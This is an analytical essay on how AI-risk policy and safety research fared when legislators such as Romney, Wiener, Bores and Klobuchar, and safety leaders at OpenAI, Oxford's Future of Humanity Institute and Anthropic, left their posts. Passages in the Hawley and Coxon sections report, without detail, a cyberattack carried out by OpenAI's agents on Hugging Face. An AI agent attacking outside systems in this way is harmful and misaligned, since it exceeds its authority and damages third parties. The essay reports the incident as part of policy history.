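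Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows could write laws in which their funder had a stake. Horizon replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic evaluation, counts it as a success that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Someone who shares Stretton's worry could see the same figure as a sign of lasting influence.

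Horizon's reply addresses the charge that the funder gave orders, but not the concern that a donor can influence Congress just by choosing which kind of expert to pay for. Still, members of Congress choose their own staff, and a legislator who wants advice on AI has few other cheap sources.

Politico's headline called the network billionaire-backed, and that label applied to all of Horizon's fellows, including specialists in biotechnology and one in space policy who were well outside the dispute. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, repeated the story and described the billionaire as left-wing. Because of one foundation's money, the same fellows could be accused of serving both the technology industry and the left.

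Anthropic has drawn similar criticism. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Amodei answered that Anthropic had praised much of the administration's AI policy, and that the California safety law it supported exempted smaller companies. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards, while others in the industry were spending against candidates such as Alex Bores of New York. The donation could make candidates who had wanted safeguards for years look as if they represented Anthropic.

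An advocacy group can protect its independence and reputation by refusing money from AI companies and their early backers, but these are the funders most willing to pay for work on AI risk. A group that turns them down may run out of money to pay its staff before the next policy window.

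## What happened when legislators who championed AI risk left office

Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress. Unlike the Genocide Convention, an AI safety bill must then be reintroduced, and its sponsor may have left by then. Colleagues usually know months ahead that a legislator is leaving, so they have time to arrange for someone to take over the work. Five legislators who worked on AI risk have left office since 2024 or will leave by January 2027, and they used that time very differently.

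### Mitt Romney's framework

Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, published a framework on "extreme" AI risks in April 2024 with Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. The framework covered only the danger that very capable models would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Under it, a company would have to notify the government before training such a model and get a licence before releasing it. The four senators left open whether a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several departments should run the scheme.

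Romney had already announced that he would not run again. In December 2024 he and his co-authors, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, introduced a bill that would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The Congress had about two weeks left, too little time for a committee to consider the bill, and it expired in January 2025 as Romney left office.

Romney's four co-sponsors stayed in the Senate, but none of them took over as the framework's champion. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review from November, describes the main proposals on the safety of advanced models and lists none of the four as a sponsor. Two of them, Reed and King, sit on the Armed Services Committee, and the defence law for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any today. That committee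 is the closest thing to a continuation of Romney's framework, though nothing links the two. His successor from Utah, John Curtis, has sponsored a bill on robocalls that use AI, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

The group had members from both parties, which should have helped it survive Romney's exit, but each member could leave it to the others to reintroduce the bill.

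In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that appears to derive from Romney's proposal. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. Romney's group had suggested that the Energy Department could run its own scheme, and both proposals apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

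Hawley and Blumenthal's bill almost certainly arose separately from Romney's framework. They had published their own framework, which included a licensing body, in September 2023, seven months before Romney's. Both groups used the same computing threshold as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and could have taken it from there. None of Romney's co-sponsors joined Hawley and Blumenthal in introducing the bill.

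Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the subcommittee that questioned Sam Altman in May 2023, both remained in the Senate, and by 2026 they had a joint bill on chatbots and minors. Hawley was also preparing to investigate OpenAI over an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Those who favour persistent individuals can fairly point out that these two senators stayed and kept producing proposals, while the four senators Romney left behind did not keep his proposal going.

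### Scott Wiener in Sacramento

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the California bill SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down, known as the "kill switch". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

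In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded another bill, SB 53, based on recommendations from Governor Newsom's own experts. The bill left out the kill switch and focused on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto.

SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year. The department can therefore continue one of a keeper's four jobs, maintaining the proposal, after Wiener leaves, although legislators can ignore its recommendations.

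Other Californian legislators were passing AI safety laws before he left. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator and former congressman Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, neither of which has a kill-switch provision. As LaCasse explains, SB 813 has a state agency designate independent organizations to assess the risks of advanced models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

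Advocacy groups provide some continuity too. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project both sponsored SB 53, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. Neither depends on Wiener's seat, and both have worked on other states' laws.

Sacramento therefore has several people ready to carry the issue, but it loses Newsom as well as Wiener in January 2027 because of term limits. Wiener had spent two years learning what Newsom would sign. Newsom has also signed bills by McNerney and Bauer-Kahan, but that experience may not help them with the next governor.

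### What Wiener can carry to Washington

Wiener won the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up after almost forty years, although she had endorsed his opponent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*. He brings a record that no other new member has, but Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, cautions that it doesn't guarantee a freshman any power over AI policy. A new member has no seniority and chairs no committee. Wiener hopes to join a select committee on AI if House Democrats create one.

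He is also asking for much more than he obtained in California. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reports that he wants Congress to act within its first 100 days. He would block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, until strong safeguards exist. He would also cap the computing power companies use for research and training. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so passing it gives him credibility on transparency rules but is poor evidence that he can win a majority for stopping a line of research.

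Parts of his work in California reached Washington before he did. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that borrows language from California's AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would let the government ask a judge to halt a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. SB 53 and a law that Illinois passed in 2026 use the same number to define a catastrophe. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* counts the Illinois law as the third state law on advanced models, after California's and New York's.

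Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiener opposes broad federal preemption, in which a national law replaces state laws, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He could vote against a bill that copies his definitions because it would displace the law they came from.

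That would also be awkward because Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, spent more than $3 million on his campaign, and his opponents made an issue of it. He answered that the group had backed him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. Voting against Anthropic's draft would at least help him show that he is independent of its money.

California's law spread to other states while Wiener was still in the state senate. The Chinese findings on departing officials are a reason to watch whether the law keeps spreading without him, which will first be possible in 2027.

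### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member with a degree in computer science, and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

By then Bores was running for the Manhattan congressional seat of the retiring Jerry Nadler. He raised $1.2 million on his first day, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, which presented his campaign and Wiener's as a test of whether the industry's money would crush candidates who campaigned on AI safety or whether those candidates would find valuable support of their own.

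Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology executives and investors, made Bores its main target. It had raised over $100 million for races across the country. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a protégé of Nadler.

Opponents of AI regulation can say that they targeted the author of a state AI law with heavy spending and that he won't be in Congress. Other legislators will have noticed that sponsoring such a bill can draw the same opposition. Leading the Future did not make this claim publicly. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails," as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported.

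Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, took the group's silence as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's organization campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act, so he has reason to play down the loss. Unknown candidates also tend to gain ground during a campaign, with or without attacks.

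Bores also had wealthy supporters. Head Topics' *San Francisco's Congressional Earthquake* lists $12 million from a committee funded by Anthropic and $8 million from its rival. The text is garbled, but the sums appear to refer to his race. If they do, he lost with more outside money behind him than against him, which equally weakens the industry's and his supporters' interpretations of his loss.

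The primary was a weak test of AI policy. Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, so voters who cared about AI safety could choose either man. But co-sponsoring a bill takes much less work than drafting it and negotiating it with a governor. If Lasher gives most of his time to other subjects, AI safety will have a supporter in that seat when it might have had a legislator who led on the issue.

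Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, won his race for the state senate in the same week that Bores lost. The White House, held by his own party, had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the industry's political spending and promised to keep working on AI in the senate. Because he is moving up within the same legislature, he keeps most of his contacts.

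The RAISE Act gives New York a way to keep working on AI risk that doesn't depend on the law's sponsor. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, devoted to this subject alone, to assess those developers and publish a report every year. California instead added duties to existing departments.

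The New York office could still lose its staff, as the White House pandemic office did. If it had no director, a legislator who noticed could ask about it at a budget hearing. Bores, the Act's sponsor, would have been the obvious person to do that, but he and Lasher, a co-sponsor, both gave up their Assembly seats to run for Congress and will leave just as the Act takes effect.

### Amy Klobuchar's unfinished bill

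Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who entered the Senate in 2007, was elected the state's governor in November 2026, midway through her term. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Senate's Tech Policy Heavyweights Eye Exit, Signaling New Era* (2026) had named her among the technology specialists the Senate expected to lose, with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Dick Durbin of Illinois. Their colleagues said the Senate would miss them but that their priorities would remain.

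Klobuchar spent much of the autumn negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that people following the talks thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OpenAI was also asking for a law, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now."

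The negotiators already had a draft that would require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explains that senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable care. The draft would also have let the government stop the release of an unsafe model and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

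The chance passed within three weeks. By 16 September, Everett and Gold judged that Congress was very unlikely to act before the midterm elections (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). On 29 September the talks were stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said the parties still had no agreement, so a committee could take up the bill only in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

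In late November the Minnesota analyst Blois Olson said Klobuchar was still working hard on AI legislation in Washington, according to WJON's *Klobuchar Balances Two Jobs And A Shutdown Deadline*. But by early December there was no sign that the three senators had introduced their bill. Cruz was already hoping the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Klobuchar becomes governor on 4 January, so she will miss almost all of that Congress.

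Her two partners will also lose their positions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Cruz will therefore give up his chairmanship, and Thune will lead a minority. The bill depended on a committee chairman, a majority leader and one trusted Democrat, and none of the three will still hold the same position.

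Several people could take over the subject. The most likely is Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who chaired it from 2021 to 2025 and could do so again. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan of 7 October, which would require developers to pass independent audits before releasing the most capable models. Mark Warner of Virginia has introduced a risk management bill with two other Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. In the House, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It is separate from his bill to put the US AI testing centre into law, and Crowell & Moring count 11 co-sponsors for it, from both parties.

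The next Congress will have plenty of draft bills, but it may lack a working relationship like Klobuchar's with Cruz. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need votes from at least four Republicans, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Cantwell knows Cruz well from running the same committee, but they have fought over state AI laws. In 2025 he tried to stop states from enforcing those laws, and she and Blackburn led the amendment that defeated his attempt. Cruz probably found it easier to support a bill that overrides state laws, and Cantwell may be less willing than Klobuchar to offer one.

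Klobuchar has unusual control over her succession because, as governor, she will be able to name her temporary replacement. CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* reports that she expects to do so. Voters will fill the seat in November 2027. She could choose somebody who cares about AI, but she can't pass on her nearly twenty years of seniority, and the appointee may spend most of the year campaigning. Olson credits her smooth transition to experienced staff who know what she wants. Any of them who follow Klobuchar to Minnesota will take their knowledge of the draft out of the Senate.

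Smaller bills also need new sponsors. When Steptoe updated its tracker in August, Klobuchar's bills on deceptive AI in elections and on AI scams had only been introduced. Durbin's bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue had passed the Senate in January but not the House. If the House doesn't pass it before the Congress ends, another senator will have to reintroduce it, and the Senate will have to pass it again.

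But keeping the same people in office doesn't guarantee progress. Chuck Schumer has remained the Democratic leader, and his colleagues chose him again on 1 December. He held nine private forums on AI for senators in 2023, and his working group produced a report in 2024 that recommended $32 billion in spending. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) partly blames the secrecy for the failure of several bipartisan AI bills. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

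### Dragoș Tudorache and the AI Act

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, left the European Parliament in July 2024, after his main work had become law. He had chaired a special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022, then led the Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI Act with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. They secured duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's original proposal had no such duties, and France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken them near the end of the negotiations. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks after Tudorache's term ended.

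Tudorache's part of the work passed to people and offices that already knew the subject. Benifei won re-election and became co-chair of a parliamentary group that monitors how the Commission applies the Act. The other co-chair, Michael McNamara of Ireland, belongs to Tudorache's political group. The permanent staff of the Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, supervise the developers of general-purpose models. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses, McNamara and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, handled the proposal for the Parliament. They had to decide how much of the original timetable to defend without Tudorache, one of the two people who had negotiated it.

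He had advantages that American legislators lack. The Parliament routinely puts members from different parties in charge of different parts of a proposed law, so he was never the only member who knew the AI Act. An EU regulation also applies in every member state without further votes in national parliaments. And his special committee had given members two years to study AI before they had to amend a law on it.

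American Democrats are now arguing over a similar committee. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu want a House select committee on AI with the power to compel evidence, and Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed one in the Senate. The House committee would give Wiener and other newcomers a place to work on AI whatever their seniority. But Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction, and Cruz said a Senate version "makes no sense". A House select committee also expires at the end of each Congress, along with its members' terms, unless the House renews it.

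### Comparing the exits

The quarrel over committees is a sign of how popular the subject has become. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Attention to AI was rising throughout these departures, so they tell us more about whether successors take up the issue than about whether it survives quiet years. Ambitious legislators were looking for AI bills to sponsor in 2026, and nobody yet knows which of them would still be doing so after ten years without an AI incident or an election decided by the issue.

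The proposals have lasted best where the legislator passed a law before leaving, partly because a law needs a majority, and that majority remains after the sponsor leaves. Romney's framework never had majority support, and his party's attitude to AI regulation changed in the month he left, so a more determined successor might have failed too. Wiener's and Klobuchar's successions have hardly begun.

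| Legislator | Exit | What the legislator carried | Who took it up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mitt Romney** | Retired, January 2025 | A licensing plan for models that could help someone carry out a mass attack | No clear successor | A published framework and a bill that died |
| **Scott Wiener** | Moves to the US House, January 2027 | SB 1047, then SB 53, and an understanding of what Newsom would sign | McNerney, Bauer-Kahan and advocacy groups | SB 53, with duties for existing state departments |
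| **Alex Bores** | Lost a congressional primary in June 2026 and leaves the Assembly at the end of the year | The RAISE Act and detailed knowledge of it | Nobody obvious in the Assembly, though Lasher shares its aims | The Act and a new state office |
| **Amy Klobuchar** | Becomes governor, January 2027 | A draft safety bill and a working relationship with Cruz | Possibly Cantwell or Warner | A draft without agreement |
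| **Dragoș Tudorache** | Left the European Parliament, July 2024 | The AI Act, jointly with Benifei | Benifei and McNamara | The Act and the Commission's AI Office |

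## What happened when safety leaders left AI companies and research institutes

A law stays in force after its sponsor leaves the legislature, but a company or university can close its AI risk team without a vote, either in the week the team's leader resigns or while the leader is still there.

### Superalignment's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it aimed to solve the problem within four years and would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to the work. The team needed that power to run experiments on large models and had to compete for it with the rest of the company.

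In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never got close to 20 per cent. Executives reassessed its allocation every quarter and routinely turned down its requests for more in between. One source added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably have counted their computing towards the total.

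Sutskever stopped working on Superalignment months before he resigned. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after that. Sutskever had been its only member with enough influence to argue for more computing power. Another source said the team had had this trouble from the start.

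Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

The resignations of Sutskever and Leike set off the closure of their team at OpenAI, but the shortage of computing power came first and contributed to Leike's resignation. If he had stayed, OpenAI could have kept the team and continued to refuse its requests for more computing power. Sutskever's absence in November, when he was still officially in charge, probably did more harm than his formal exit in May.

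When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it told Bloomberg that spreading the staff across the company would help it meet its safety goals, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said they wanted to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was currently developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. This is reasonable because researchers can check their ideas against a model that exists. But it also replaced the problem Superalignment had worked on with a nearer one, and left no team whose main job was to argue for work on the safety of future models.

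A few weeks later OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on critical decisions (Fortune, 2024). Such a committee can object to a release, but it doesn't do research. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August. Collin Burns, who would later run the US AI testing centre for four days, was one of them.

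### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's exit from OpenAI in October 2024 is the clearest case of a departure that ended a team. He led AGI Readiness, which advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely, thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, and had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial.

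Nothing in Brundage's account suggests that OpenAI had decided to close the team before he resigned. The company could have kept it going under a successor. Instead it moved the team's economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and moved everyone else to other teams. A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, and cited his departure and the team's closure as reasons in a farewell message.

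Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Altman had announced a month earlier. But in early 2026 OpenAI closed that team as well and moved its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Any of Brundage's projects still running there needed a new team within about sixteen months of the transfer.

Achiam's exit cannot have caused the closure of his team, Mission Alignment, because he resigned in July, about five months after it closed. OpenAI gave him the title of "chief futurist" before he left. The closure may have contributed to his decision, but he could have had other reasons.

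OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mostly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix, though it was also responsible for checking that OpenAI's own operations were consistent with that mission. Some reports treat it as the successor to Superalignment, which did technical research on controlling future systems, and so exaggerate what OpenAI lost when it closed Mission Alignment. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a broader description from the company, which had said the team's work was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

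### Safety work without a separate team

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in July 2026, putting its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics argue that a safety team reporting to a research executive has less power to delay a product.

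The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks, but not on whether this still counts as a Preparedness team.

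The work continued, and in early August OpenAI slowed the development of its next model because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Supporters of the reorganization can cite this as evidence that people placed close to the engineers can still stop a model. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it came from the new structure or mostly from work the Preparedness team did before July.

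Over these three years, OpenAI preserved the testing of its current models much better than it preserved research into controlling much more capable ones. The company needs test results each time it releases a model. Research that might produce results in four years has no such deadline, so it depends more on having a team, a budget and somebody senior to defend it, as earthquake policy does in a decade without earthquakes.

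### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, while its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was still in charge. He had started it in 2005 as a three-year project to study humanity's long-term prospects. Its researchers helped make human extinction an academic subject, and from about 2011 they worked increasingly on AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as a chapter of a book on existential risk and grew too long for it.

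The Future of Humanity Institute did not run out of money. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the final report by one of its longest-serving researchers, records that Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments, and from 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds.

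The institute could not survive such a freeze for long because it hired people on contracts of two or three years. Bostrom and his colleagues kept contracts short so that they could take a chance on unusual candidates, and they offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of those they hired. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff. If it had extended contracts at that rate across the whole staff and replaced nobody, about 12 would have been left after three years. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

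Sandberg calls this "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of effort, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small approved grant into the institute's account. Sandberg also accepts part of the blame. He says the institute didn't invest enough in university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too big for one. He warns that his account is not unbiased, and the faculty might well describe the same years differently.

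Bostrom's reputation suffered during the freeze. In January 2023 he apologized for an email he sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, in which he used a racist slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university condemned the email and investigated. Bostrom said the investigators accepted that his apology was sincere and did not consider him a racist.

The hiring freeze began about three years before the email became public, so the email cannot explain it. By the time the email came out, the Future of Humanity Institute had lost many of its leading researchers. The scandal may have left Bostrom with fewer defenders when the faculty decided about the contracts later that year, but nobody has produced evidence that it affected the decision. In its closing statement, the institute attributed its end to the faculty and did not mention the email.

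Neither Bostrom's persistence nor its own money was enough to save the Future of Humanity Institute. It had its own name, staff and purpose, but it could not hire anyone or spend a grant without the faculty's approval, so it was less of a standing organization than it looked. The same was true of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a public mandate but no control over its computing power.

### What people took with them

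The institute's largest team survived the closure because it had left three years earlier. Allan Dafoe had joined in 2017 to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. In 2021 the team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its members continued to work together on the same subject and could now hire.

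The institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had also helped to establish the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became the centre's first executive director. Sandberg describes such departures as part of the plan, which was to develop a neglected topic until others took it seriously, then let it go and start on the next one. The institute therefore achieved a kind of succession, although it never replaced its director.

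Some of the same people appear later in the history of AI risk. Leike had worked with the institute's researchers on technical safety in 2016. Brundage held a research post at Oxford before joining OpenAI, and the institute counts his 2018 paper on malicious uses of AI among its most important. Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress with Sam Bankman-Fried's financial support, had been part of Dafoe's programme.

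People who left OpenAI also continued their work elsewhere. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic to do similar research to what he had done at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, now runs the AI Futures Project. In the other direction, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness.

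These people had an advantage over the collaborators of the scientists who died, because a researcher who changes employer can bring colleagues along and keep working with them. But Leike could not take OpenAI's promise of computing power with him to Anthropic. Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems, although he thought enough was public for his purposes.

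OpenAI could also restrict what former employees said. Kahn reports that its separation agreements let it take back shares from those who criticized it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, the company had never enforced it, and he would change it. While the clause was in place, a researcher who left to warn the public might have risked losing most of their savings.

These careers don't show that an agenda always survives when its host institution closes. Journalists follow the people who found good positions, and Sandberg, who says the institute's junior researchers have "gone on to great things", is a former colleague. Funding for AI research was also growing throughout this period. If a government closed its only volcano observatory, the staff would have far fewer places to go.

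### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, did not lead a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was "acting responsibly". Two days later his post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

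Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and received much less attention. Coxon's resignation stood out partly because he gave up his equity. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had left two months before he would have received his shares, so he could not profit from exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's technology was. His colleagues' response may have mattered more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years above 10 per cent. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so his warning could not be dismissed as a former employee's grudge.

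Some members of Congress who rarely spoke about AI also reacted. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special House session, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. LaCasse wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with Ted Cruz and John Thune. That can't be right, because Thune had already described the bill in July, as The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* notes. At most, Coxon pressured the senators to finish it.

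Besides Coxon, another possible cause of this attention was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Within two weeks, House members had a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. When ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on 15 September asking for legislation, they relied mainly on incidents that companies had disclosed. The attack had given Congress a reason to act, and Coxon then gave legislators who already had bills an occasion to press for them. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, asked for a vote on their year-old bill.

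President Trump called the fears a "hoax", and the House went into recess a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. By the end of the month, the Senate talks had stalled. Some lawmakers stayed interested, however. In November, two of the Democrats who signed the September letter, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, joined the Republican Celeste Maloy to publish an outline for a broad AI safety law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

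Coxon drew attention to the issue but had no worked-out proposal, so others decided how to use that attention. Five days after he resigned, he suggested on television that the companies regulate themselves while Congress prepared a long-term framework. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin, who told reporters the same day that self-regulation was "not going to work". Coxon told the council that the kill switch it was considering might help for a while but that the companies needed to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

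Nobody yet knows whether Coxon will keep the issue alive, since a resignation makes news only once. Kokotajlo, who testified at the same hearing, had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier. He was still speaking about the danger, and he now had an organization to help him do it.
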